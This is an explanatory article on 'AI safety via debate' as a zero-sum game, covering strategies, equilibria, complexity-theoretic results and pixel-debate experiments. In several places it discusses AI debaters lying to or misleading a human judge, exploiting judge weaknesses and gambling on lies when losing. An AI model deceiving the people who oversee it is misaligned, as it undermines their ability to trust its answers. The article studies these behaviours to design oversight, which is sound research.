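# AI debate as a zero-sum game: strategies, histories and judging

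## The debate game: players, histories, strategies and the judge's verdict

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for their human supervisors. Two AI systems, the debaters, answer a question and argue about their answers in front of a judge, usually a human. The judge names a winner, and training rewards each debater only for winning. Since one debater wins exactly when the other loses, the contest is a zero-sum game, and researchers have used game theory to study what two very capable debaters would end up saying. Some expect honest argument, some expect the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and some expect honesty only under carefully designed rules.

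Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) because the usual ways of teaching a system what people want do not work for the hardest tasks. If a task is easy, a person can demonstrate it. If it is harder, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person may be unable to demonstrate it but can still recognise a good backflip and reward it. For still harder tasks, the judge can neither produce a good answer nor recognise one. The paper compares debate to the board game Go. When AlphaZero, a program much stronger than any human player, suggests a move, a novice cannot tell whether it is good. But if AlphaZero plays the rest of the game against a copy of itself, the novice only has to count the score.

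The rules they gave are short:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. Each debater maximises its probability of winning.

The debate trains the debaters. Once they have learned to play, a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

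In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) complained that the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues mentions the zero-sum game only briefly and neither formalises nor analyses it. This is slightly unfair, since the 2018 paper gives numbered rules and a theorem about optimal play, but it does not spell out a set of strategies. Later authors did, and their versions of the game differ mainly in notation.

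### Histories and strategies

Game theorists use extensive games to describe contests in which players move in turn. Osborne's textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2004) defines such a game by four parts: the players, the complete sequences of actions that can occur, a rule for who moves after each incomplete sequence, and the players' preferences over the complete sequences.

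In a debate the players are the two debaters. A history is the question, the answers and all arguments made so far:

h = (q, a₁, a₂, s₁, …, sₖ)

Here q is the question, a₁ and a₂ are the answers, and s₁ to sₖ are the arguments. Once the debaters have used all their turns, the history is complete and is called a transcript. Each debater has read everything said before its turn, so this part of the game formally has perfect information. However, Irving and colleagues added that debaters with limited computing power cannot see each other's thoughts, which makes the game somewhat like one with imperfect information.

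A pure strategy assigns one argument to every history at which the debater may have to speak, so it covers more than an everyday plan would. Under Osborne's definition, a strategy that opens with one statement must still specify what the debater would do later if it had opened with a different one. He concedes that "strategy" is a poor word for this. Any method that solves the game backwards from its last move has to fill in these extra instructions, even though they seem unnecessary.

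A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Alternatively, the debater can draw each argument at random from a distribution that depends on the history, as a language model does when it samples its next words. Both approaches allow the same behaviour if the debater remembers the whole debate.

The AI papers use the same idea. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), each message is a function of the question and all the messages from earlier rounds. Both debaters speak in every round, and turn-taking is a special case in which they alternate sending empty messages. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a debater's strategy set might be all the language models of a given architecture and size. Choosing a model's weights would then mean choosing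 a strategy, and training would be a search through the set.

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) fully specify a small debate game in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*. Each side argues for a different treatment for a patient with sepsis. The possible arguments are 44 facts about the patient, and the sides take turns revealing one that the judge has not yet seen. A strategy maps the facts revealed so far to the next fact to reveal. At the end, the judge, a model trained to imitate human preferences, scores both treatments using only the revealed facts. The side whose treatment scores higher gets +1, the other gets −1, and a tie gives both 0.

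### The judge as a function

The judge is a function J from transcripts to numbers between 0 and 1. For a transcript t, J(t) is the probability that debater 1 wins, and 1 − J(t) is the probability that debater 2 wins. These probabilities sum to one, but subtracting one half from each makes them sum to zero without changing either debater's preferences.

A judge that decides without randomness always returns 0 or 1. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses yes-or-no verdicts like these. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), the judge publishes a table in advance that gives each side's chance of winning for every pair of arguments. In the experiments in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the judge was a language model that ended each response with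 a probability for each debater's answer, and the debaters received those probabilities as rewards.

Whether a debater is rewarded for the verdict or for a score affects how it plays. Irving and colleagues pointed out that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, which worsens the expected score but raises the chance of winning. A losing debater rewarded only for the verdict has the same reason to gamble, perhaps on a subtle argument or a lie. Rewarding debaters by score would penalise the gamble on average, but it would require more of the judge.

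In the basic model, only the debaters are players, and the judge J stays fixed while they look for their best play. Some models give the judge a strategy too. Irving and colleagues trained the judge before their image debates and then kept it fixed. Training it together with the debaters would have required knowing the truth during the game, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge.

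### What each debater maximises

Write σ₁ and σ₂ for the two debaters' strategies, mixed ones included, and W(σ₁, σ₂) for the expected value of J(t) when they play them. Debater 1 wants the strategy with the best worst case:

max over σ₁ of [ min over σ₂ of W(σ₁, σ₂) ]

Debater 2 wants the same for its own chance of winning:

max over σ₂ of [ min over σ₁ of (1 − W(σ₁, σ₂)) ]

Each calculation gives that debater's maximin value. In a zero-sum game, it is accurate to plan for the worst case, because an opponent who does the best it can for itself also does the most harm to the debater.

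John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies has a value v such that debater 1 can guarantee itself at least v and debater 2 can hold debater 1 to at most v. Debater 2's maximin value is then 1 − v. If the players move in turn with perfect information, neither needs to randomise, and one can find v by backward induction. This method first finds the last speaker's best argument after every history at which it could be speaking. It replaces each of those histories with the resulting win probability, then repeats the process for the speaker before, back to the start of the debate.

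### Two arguments each

Suppose the answers are fixed and each debater makes one argument. Debater 1 can argue A or B, and debater 2 can argue C or D. Each entry is debater 1's chance of winning.

| | Debater 2 argues C | Debater 2 argues D |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 argues A** | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **Debater 1 argues B** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose debater 1 speaks first. If it argues A, debater 2 replies with D, and debater 1 wins with probability 0.3. If it argues B, debater 2's best reply is C, and debater 1 wins with probability 0.4. So debater 1 argues B. Choosing randomly between A and B would not help, because debater 2 hears the argument before replying.

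Now suppose both debaters speak at once. Debater 2 can still counter any argument that debater 1 is certain to use, so debater 1 should choose at random. If it argues A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7, it wins against C with probability (2/7 × 0.8) + (5/7 × 0.4) = 18/35, or about 0.514. Against D it wins with probability (2/7 × 0.3) + (5/7 × 0.6), also 18/35. Debater 2 can prevent it from doing better by arguing C with probability 3/7 and D with probability 4/7, so the value of the game is 18/35.

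If debater 1 speaks last, it answers C with A and wins with probability 0.8, or answers D with B and wins with probability 0.6. Debater 2 anticipates this and opens with D, so debater 1 wins with probability 0.6.

The judge is the same in all three cases. What changes is the set of strategies. When debater 2 replies, it no longer chooses between C and D but between four rules for replying:

| | Always C | Always D | C after A, D after B | D after A, C after B |
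|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 argues A** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **Debater 1 argues B** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last column ties with another column for the lowest number in each row, so debater 2 can do no better than that rule, and debater 1's best row against it gives 0.4. Heckett and Conitzer note that one can rewrite any debate with several rounds as a table like this, but the description may become enormously larger.

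### The advantage of speaking last

The ordering 0.4, 18/35, 0.6 reflects a general rule. In any table, the largest row minimum is no greater than the smallest column maximum, because the player who moves second can tailor the reply to the first move. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, apply the same inequality to longer debates in which the debaters take turns revealing facts, and conclude that the second debater always has an advantage. This assumes that the order of the arguments doesn't affect how the judge weighs them. A judge who gives more weight to first impressions could favour the first debater.

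Moving second was an advantage in the image experiment of Irving and colleagues. Two debaters claimed different digits for a handwritten numeral and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge who saw nothing else. One debater was honest and the other had to lie. With six pixels in all, the honest debater won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. With four pixels, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%. Turn order mattered far more in a variant where the liar did not have to name its digit in advance. With four pixels in that variant, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. Irving and colleagues explain the advantage by strategy stealing. If the first mover had a winning strategy, the second mover could adopt it by ignoring the previous move each time.

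They also suggested that the debaters could speak simultaneously, which is fair but may be noisier and harder to learn. Alternatively, they could debate twice with the roles exchanged, which doubles the judge's reading. The judge could also give the disadvantaged side a fixed bonus, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 points, but this only works if the judge can produce smooth scores. Choosing the order by coin toss takes even less effort, and gives debater 1 an average of 0.5 in the example.

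### Which strategies count as a solution

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing alone. At the equilibrium of the simultaneous version of the example, debater 1 plays its two arguments with probabilities 2/7 and 5/7, and debater 2 plays its two with probabilities 3/7 and 4/7. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne 2005), a survey of the basic theory, points out that a player that mixes must be indifferent between the arguments it mixes, so it has no reason to keep to the exact proportions. Debater 1 could argue A every time against debater 2's equilibrium mixture and still win with probability 18/35. Its chance of winning would fall only once debater 2 noticed and changed its own strategy in response.

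All Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same expected payoffs, so we can speak of the value of a debate without saying which equilibrium the debaters have reached. The equilibria may still differ in what the debaters say, including which answer they give. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in the prover-estimator paper, call a protocol successful only if every equilibrium of its game leads to correct answers on almost all questions.

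Backward induction gives a stricter solution, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each debater's strategy is a best response after every history, including histories that never arise when both follow their strategies. This rules out a strategy that would answer some argument badly, even if the opponent never makes that argument.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium one debater, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other observes it and responds. This is different from speaking first, because the leader can reveal its strategy without revealing which argument it will make. In the example, debater 1 gets 0.4 if it commits openly to a single argument, but still gets 18/35 if it commits openly to the mixture of 2/7 and 5/7 and debater 2 doesn't know which argument has come up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the Stackelberg solution because they build a good opponent for a debater by playing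 that debater repeatedly against itself, which works only once the debater's strategy is fixed.

The most demanding solution is a dominant strategy, which is at least as good as any other against every opponent. In the example, when debater 2 speaks second, its strategy "D after A, C after B" is dominant. When both debaters speak at once, neither has a dominant strategy, since A is better against C and B is better against D. If the 0.3 in the table were 0.7, A would be dominant for debater 1, who would then secure 0.7 in any speaking order. A judge can also create dominant strategies on purpose. Heckett and Conitzer consider a judge who announces a ranking of all possible arguments beforehand and lets the higher-ranked argument win. Each side should then make its highest-ranked available argument, and doesn't need to know anything about the other side.

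### How fast the strategies multiply

If each debater has two arguments, the game fits in a small table. Suppose instead that the debate lasts four turns, debater 1 opens, and a debater can make any of ten statements at each turn.

Debater 1 speaks at the start, which is one history, and again after two statements, which can be any of 10 × 10 = 100 histories. It needs an instruction for each of these 101 histories, with ten options each, so it has 10¹⁰¹ pure strategies. Debater 2 speaks after one statement (10 histories) and after three (1,000 histories), so it has 10¹⁰¹⁰ pure strategies. The game has only 10,000 possible transcripts. Leaving out instructions for histories that a debater's own choices rule out reduces the counts to 10¹¹ and 10¹¹⁰, still too many to list.

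Backward induction avoids the problem here because it works through histories instead of strategies. It makes 1,111 choices, one for each history at which somebody speaks, and a computer can do that instantly. But backward induction is also impractical for debates in natural language. Chen and colleagues put the number of possible statements at 2ⁿ, where n is the length of a response and can be in the hundreds or thousands. If n is 1,000, a debater has about 10³⁰¹ options in a single turn. Even the sepsis debate, in which each side reveals three facts, can end in about seven million different sets of six facts, and Sukovic and Radanovic trained neural networks to approximate good play instead of computing it. The minimax theorem still guarantees that a finite debate has a value, but it gives no practical way to find the strategies that achieve it.

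### Winning and being right

W does not include the correct answer, so each debater's payoff depends on whether it persuaded the judge, not on whether it was right. The two-by-two table does not show which debater is defending the truth. The debaters' best strategies are the same either way, but simultaneous debate leads the judge to the right answer with probability 18/35 if debater 1 is defending the truth and 17/35 if debater 2 is.

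Irving and colleagues left truth out of the payoff because they had no prior definition of honesty to reward, and designers who could tell which debater was honest would hardly need the debate. In their game, debaters may choose which answer to defend, and may agree with each other. Many experiments remove that choice. For example, the instructions to debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assign each of them a statement, forbid conceding, and describe winning the game as "the primary objective".

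Researchers therefore measure winning and correctness separately. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a debater's win rate as the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, averaged over both assignments of sides. It defines judge accuracy as the share of debates between two copies of one model in which the judge picks the true answer. The two measures can differ widely, because identical copies that swap sides each win half the time on average, whether the judge is always right or always wrong.

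Lechner and colleagues keep two counts for a debater that proposes and defends an answer: the rounds in which the verdict goes against the answer, and the rounds in which the answer is false. A false answer that survives the debate adds only to the second count. If the debaters know the judge's rule, and the rule lets them defend an answer against every objection exactly when it is true, then best play brings both counts to zero. The zero-sum payoffs do not help meet this condition, which concerns the judge.

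The simplest case of Sornwanee's model has two debaters and two possible answers. One debater names an answer, and the other hears it before naming its own. If they agree, the user accepts the answer and picks one of the debaters at random as the winner. If they differ, both present evidence until the user's prior opinion no longer matters, and the user sides with the answer that has the more convincing evidence. Each debater mainly wants to be picked as the winner, but also cares slightly whether the user ends up right.

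Suppose evidence for the truth is slightly more convincing than evidence for the falsehood. If the opener has named the false answer, the second debater wins by naming the true one. If the opener has named the true answer, the second debater loses by contradicting it and has an even chance of winning by agreeing. The second debater therefore names the truth in either case. The opener can foresee this, so both give the correct answer, even if they would mildly prefer the user to be wrong. If evidence for the falsehood is slightly more convincing instead, then by the same backward induction both debaters give the false answer, even if they would mildly prefer the user to be right.

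## The view that the best strategy is to tell the truth

In Sornwanee's example, both debaters told the truth only because the evidence for it was slightly more convincing. Researchers who are optimistic about debate expect the truth to have this kind of advantage most of the time. Irving and colleagues built their proposal on what they called the central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They added that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting. If it does, they hope for three more things:

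1. In every Nash equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and look for details and counterarguments that the other has missed.
2. Training can find strategies close to an equilibrium, for example through self-play, in which copies of one model play both sides and learn from the results.
3. At equilibrium, the debaters are about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures.

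None of these follows from the central claim alone. For instance, once both debaters have become honest, they might forget how to expose a liar, and one could then win by lying again.

The central claim rests on the intuition that a lie has to fit the facts around it. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with a game for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything they like, but each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims that the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs a second lie to protect the first. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues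 played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew what they were doing. However, the game favours honesty because every dispute can be narrowed to a pixel, which neither debater can fake.

The claim is also about lies, which differ from errors. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater is lying only if it believes its own side is false. A debater that sincerely believes something false may defend it as well as its opponent defends the truth. If debaters are persuasive because they are sincere, debate rewards the truth only as far as the debaters know it.

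The hope that debate will not limit capability matters because developers are unlikely to adopt a safe method that produces much weaker systems. Debate places no restriction on how the models are built. It might still make them less capable, since a model may need more capacity to win a debate about an answer than to know the answer. Irving and colleagues replied that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and that an answer nobody can explain may be too dangerous to use.

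### One line of argument for a whole tree

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns because it has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a poor signal for when to stop, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before Alice mentioned the passport, and sure of Alaska before Bob mentioned the expedited one.

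The full case for an answer is a tree of objections, replies to those objections, and so on. With ten possible statements per turn, six turns give a million lines of argument, and the judge hears only one. The judge can assess the answer from that line because each debater has picked the branch that is best for itself. If Bob had a better objection to Alaska than suggesting Bali, he would have made it. So if Alaska survives that objection, it would also have survived the weaker ones. This is backward induction again, with the debaters doing the search and the judge seeing only the result.

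Even a debate with two moves saves the judge a lot of work. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice has to open with the best one in the world, because otherwise Bob names a better one and wins. The judge only has to compare two destinations, however many there are.

Telling the truth is the best strategy only if debaters have to stick to their answers. If Alice proposes Alaska, then switches to Hawaii when her opponent proposes Bali, she should lose, because she has admitted that Bali beats Alaska. The judge also has to accept that refuting one of a debater's points is enough to defeat them, even if they made several others. Irving and colleagues noted that these rules differ from ordinary conversation, where people learn from each other and change their minds, and from competitive debating, which penalises a speaker who leaves points unanswered. Arguments that add up many weak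 pieces of evidence are harder to fit into this form. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters should state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated it. They wanted experiments before trusting such debates, since people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

### From direct judging to PSPACE

To find out how much a debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice argues for yes on a yes-or-no question, Bob argues for no, and Alice wins if H returns 1. Complexity theorists group questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them, and each extra move in the debate leads to a class at least as large as the one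 before.

| Moves before the verdict | The answer is yes exactly when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| n, a fixed number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1 | ΣₙP |
| polynomially many | the same formula, with more moves for longer questions | PSPACE |

P contains the questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer by itself. Irving and colleagues compared P to supervised learning, where a system copies answers that people can already give.

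NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a short proof, called a witness, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Finding a factor of a huge number may be hard, but checking one takes a single division. "AI safety via debate" compares NP to reinforcement learning from human judgements, which suits tasks like a simulated backflip.

A second move lets Bob challenge Alice's witness. A question with the form of Σ₂P is "Is there a timetable that still works whichever half of the trains break down?" Alice proposes a timetable, Bob names the broken trains, and H checks whether the rest can still run. A third move lets Alice reply with another witness, and so on. Together, the classes for every fixed number of moves make up the polynomial hierarchy.

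PSPACE contains every question that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and what a physical system with a small description will look like after exponentially many steps.

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves gives the right answer.

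Irving and colleagues took the method for turning a computation into a debate from a textbook, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches how it works. Suppose an algorithm answers the question using m bits of memory. Its memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so it finishes within 2ᵐ steps, because otherwise it would repeat a state and run forever. Alice claims that it finishes with "yes", and states what the memory contains halfway through. Bob picks the half of the computation that he disputes. Alice states the contents halfway through that half, Bob picks again, and after m rounds they are arguing about a single step. The judge checks that step against the algorithm's instructions. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one half is false at every stage, so Bob can always pick a false one.

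A debate can be read as a formula stating that Alice has a first move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a next move, and so on, until the judge H returns 1. The correct answer is yes exactly when this formula is true. If it is true, Alice can always choose a move that keeps the rest of it true whatever Bob says, so H returns 1. If it is false, Bob always has a reply that keeps the rest false, so H returns 0. The debater defending the correct answer therefore wins under optimal play.

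Debates of this kind cannot go beyond PSPACE, since a computer can search the whole tree while holding only one line of argument in memory at a time. Debates with other rules can go further. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP, the class of questions whose yes answers have proofs that may be exponentially long.

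The mathematics is much older than AI debate. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Chandra and colleagues, who studied the same question in different terms in 1981. Demirci and Say explain in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) that the "alternating" machines of 1981 correspond exactly to a judge without randomness who reads a debate between a prover and a refuter. Irving and colleagues contributed the idea of using the game to train AI systems.

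The theorem is a little less impressive than it looks because nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. It is therefore conceivable that a polynomial-time judge could answer all these questions without any debaters. Almost no complexity theorist believes this, but the recent run of AI proofs has not ruled it out. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, wrote that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October brought the question of whether P equals NP no closer to an answer. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that in November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for it.

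A single prover is enough to reach PSPACE if the judge can toss coins and ask the prover questions. This is the theorem IP = PSPACE. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols as an alternative to debate for AI safety. Adding a second debater therefore needs a further justification, such as sparing the judge the work of devising the questions.

### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues used the example of counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. Testing whether one number is prime is easy, but there are 2ⁿ of them to test. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until only one number is left.

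Take the numbers from 0 to 15. Six of them are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven.

| Ranges Alice counts | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 and 8–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–11 and 12–15 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 8–11 |
| 8–9 and 10–11 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 8–9 |
| 8 and 9 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

Alice ends up claiming that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she had to put it somewhere, because the judge checks at each stage that her two counts add up to her previous count. If she had said six and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

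For numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, of which there are about 10³⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds. The judge does 100 additions and tests one number. The debaters do far more work, since the fastest method Irving and colleagues cited for counting these primes takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, or about 10¹⁵ when n is 100.

Bob needs this computing power as much as Alice does. In the small example, if Bob couldn't count primes and picked a half at random each time, he would reach the false claim about 9 with probability 1/16. With 100 rounds, his chance would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. As soon as he picked a true half, Alice could tell the truth for the rest of the debate and win.

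Halving also works for checking a long simulation, but only a deterministic one. If each step involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the chance events so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is very improbable. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2023) introduced doubly-efficient debate, they objected that the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later called the original assumption "too-strong" in the prover-estimator paper. Real debaters can miss a flaw, and some arguments contain flaws that neither side can find.

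The theorem also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and who is chosen to suit the problem. For each problem in PSPACE, there is some judge H that makes honest play optimal. A developer who hires people to judge debates can't choose H this way, and people may be biased towards what they already believe. Irving and colleagues argued that the theorem at least suggests a threshold of judge quality above which the debaters' ability is the only practical limit. Whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question, and the theorem gives no estimate of where it lies.

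The theorem is about optimal play, which no trained system will reach on hard questions. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss an argument but would not deliberately mislead anyone. They admitted this hope was "far from a solid argument" and called the comparison with complexity classes an analogy. They didn't expect any practical system to solve all of PSPACE. They concluded from the theorem that the judge's limited ability need not limit what the debaters can learn.

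Seven years later, Buhl and colleagues, again including Irving, set a similar but more modest goal: a debate game in which honesty is the best response at equilibrium and debaters with realistic computing power can reach that equilibrium in training. They also needed human judgements that reward correct answers reliably enough. They asked for an approximate equilibrium, in which the system answers at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, rather than perfect play. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since designed a protocol that makes honesty a dominant strategy for a restricted class of problems.

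Some questions are too hard for any debate of reasonable length, and the honest answer to them is "I don't know". Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward this answer, but only if the debater can defend it. They warned that debate would become useless if "I don't know" were a winning answer to every question. Suppose the question is who wins a certain game with best play, and the debate can last 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves are too few to settle it. The debaters then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice's claim was false, and if he doesn't, she has supported it.

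### How much of the debate the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have far too much to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the bits the judge has to read. One debater argues that a yes-or-no function f of an n-bit input has value 0, and the other argues that it has value 1. They take turns writing messages, with no limit on the length of the debate. The judge then reads bits from the input and the transcript one at a time, and can choose each one based on what it has already read. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the fewest bits that are always enough for the judge under some protocol in which the honest debater can beat any opponent.

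Suppose a circuit with s gates computes f, where each gate calculates one bit from two earlier bits. Then DQC(f) is at most log₂(s) + 3. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice, who argues for 0, writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob, who argues for 1, writes the number of one gate. He picks a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or the output gate if Alice has given it the value 1.
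3. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then reads Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the gate is wrong, or if it is the output gate and has the value 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If f is 0, Alice writes the true values and Bob has no error to point to. If f is 1, the true values end in 1 and she loses. To end in 0, she has to falsify the output of at least one gate. The first gate she falsifies has correct inputs and a wrong output, so Bob points to it.

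For a circuit with a million gates, log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9, so Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate. Alice writes a million bits. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits and at most three of Alice's, for a total of at most 23.

The judge could also follow the debaters through the circuit from its output back to one of its inputs. At each AND gate, the debater arguing for 0 names one of the gate's inputs that it says is 0. At each OR gate, the other debater names one that it says is 1. The judge has to read every move, which takes 1,001 bits instead of 23 if the million gates form a thousand layers of a thousand gates each.

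The paper's main theorem applies Alice's trick to the judge. After an ordinary debate, Alice also writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have made to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in it. A polynomial-time judge corresponds to a circuit of polynomial size, say nᶜ gates, so the new judge needs only c·log₂(n) + 3 bits. The theorem covers all of PSPACE, and also PSPACE/poly, which gives the algorithm a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the input's length.

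Conversely, every function with DQC(f) = O(log n), meaning at most some constant multiple of log n, is in PSPACE/poly. A judge that reads at most a·log₂(n) bits can look at fewer than nᵃ different places across all the paths its reading could take. The debaters can skip any round that the judge would never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The advice string can supply the judge's reading plan as a table of polynomial size. So PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of functions with DQC(f) = O(log n).

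Brown-Cohen and colleagues were slightly too optimistic in concluding that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Twenty is roughly the minimum for a function that depends on every bit of such an input, since a judge that reads fewer bits can't reach all million positions. The upper bound depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. If that circuit has n² gates for an n-bit input, or 10¹² here, the bound is 43 bits, which is still very few.

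Letting the judge toss coins barely reduces how much it must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a randomised judge with an error rate of at most one third must still read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits. This is consistent with an older result by Condon and colleagues, which Demirci and Say describe, that a randomised judge can settle any PSPACE question after reading only a constant number of bits of the debate. Condon and colleagues counted only bits of the debate, while debate query complexity also counts the bits of the question that the judge reads.

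It would be hard to show that any natural problem needs much more reading than this. If a problem in NP had a debate query complexity of at least log₂(n) + 6, it would need circuits with at least 8n gates, by the bound for circuits. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues released the paper in February 2026, the best lower bound they knew of for the circuit size of a problem in NP was about 5n.

All these results assume unlimited debaters, as the original theorem does, and they also assume that everyone knows the circuit. A person judging an argument in ordinary language has no numbered list of gates, and understanding one disputed sentence can take much longer than reading 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debates between language models would show anything like this logarithmic growth.

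### Debating handwritten digits

In 2018, language models were not good enough to hold a useful debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, using the pixel game whose results by turn order appear above. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few pixels chosen at random from the digit's strokes. It named the right digit for 59.4% of images when given six random pixels and 48.2% when given four.

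Next, the honest debater and the liar chose the pixels, with the liar committed to one false digit. The judge picked whichever of the two claimed digits better fitted the revealed pixels, ignoring the other eight digits. Both debaters used tree search rather than a trained model. Before each move, the search tried out 10,000 continuations of the game, with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore approximated optimal play but did not test whether training would find it.

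| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, liar commits to one digit | Debate, liar does not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The percentages are the share of images for which the judge chose the true digit, with debate results averaged over who moved first. Debate helped in every case, even though an opponent trying to deceive the judge chose half the pixels.

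Commitment made a large difference. Without it, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong one. Suppose the image shows a 5. If the liar has committed to 8, the honest debater only has to reveal pixels that fit a 5 and not an 8. A liar who hasn't committed can start with a pixel that would suit several wrong digits, see what the honest debater reveals, and then push the judge towards whichever wrong digit still looks plausible. The honest debater then has to rule out all nine wrong digits with only two or three pixels.

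The version with commitment was also hard for the honest debater. For each image, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. Since the search was noisy, taking the best of nine gave the liar some wins by luck, so they averaged three runs for each lie. Without this averaging, the honest debater's results were only slightly lower, at 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

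The prime-counting debate has the same requirement, because without it Alice could escape refutation forever by revising her earlier totals. The requirement also matters in debates about long proofs. Irving and colleagues imagined Alice attacking a proof of thousands of pages by saying that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, which commits her to accepting everything before it. If Bob defends the lemma by citing an earlier theorem, she can't reject that theorem too, so the dispute has to shrink until the judge can check it.

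The experiment with digits tested only part of the central claim. The debaters had an advantage over the judge because they could see the image, whereas the systems that debate is meant to supervise would have an advantage because they reason better. According to Buhl and colleagues, later experiments with people and language models also found gains when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but these gains have not carried over to debates where the debaters had little or no extra information.

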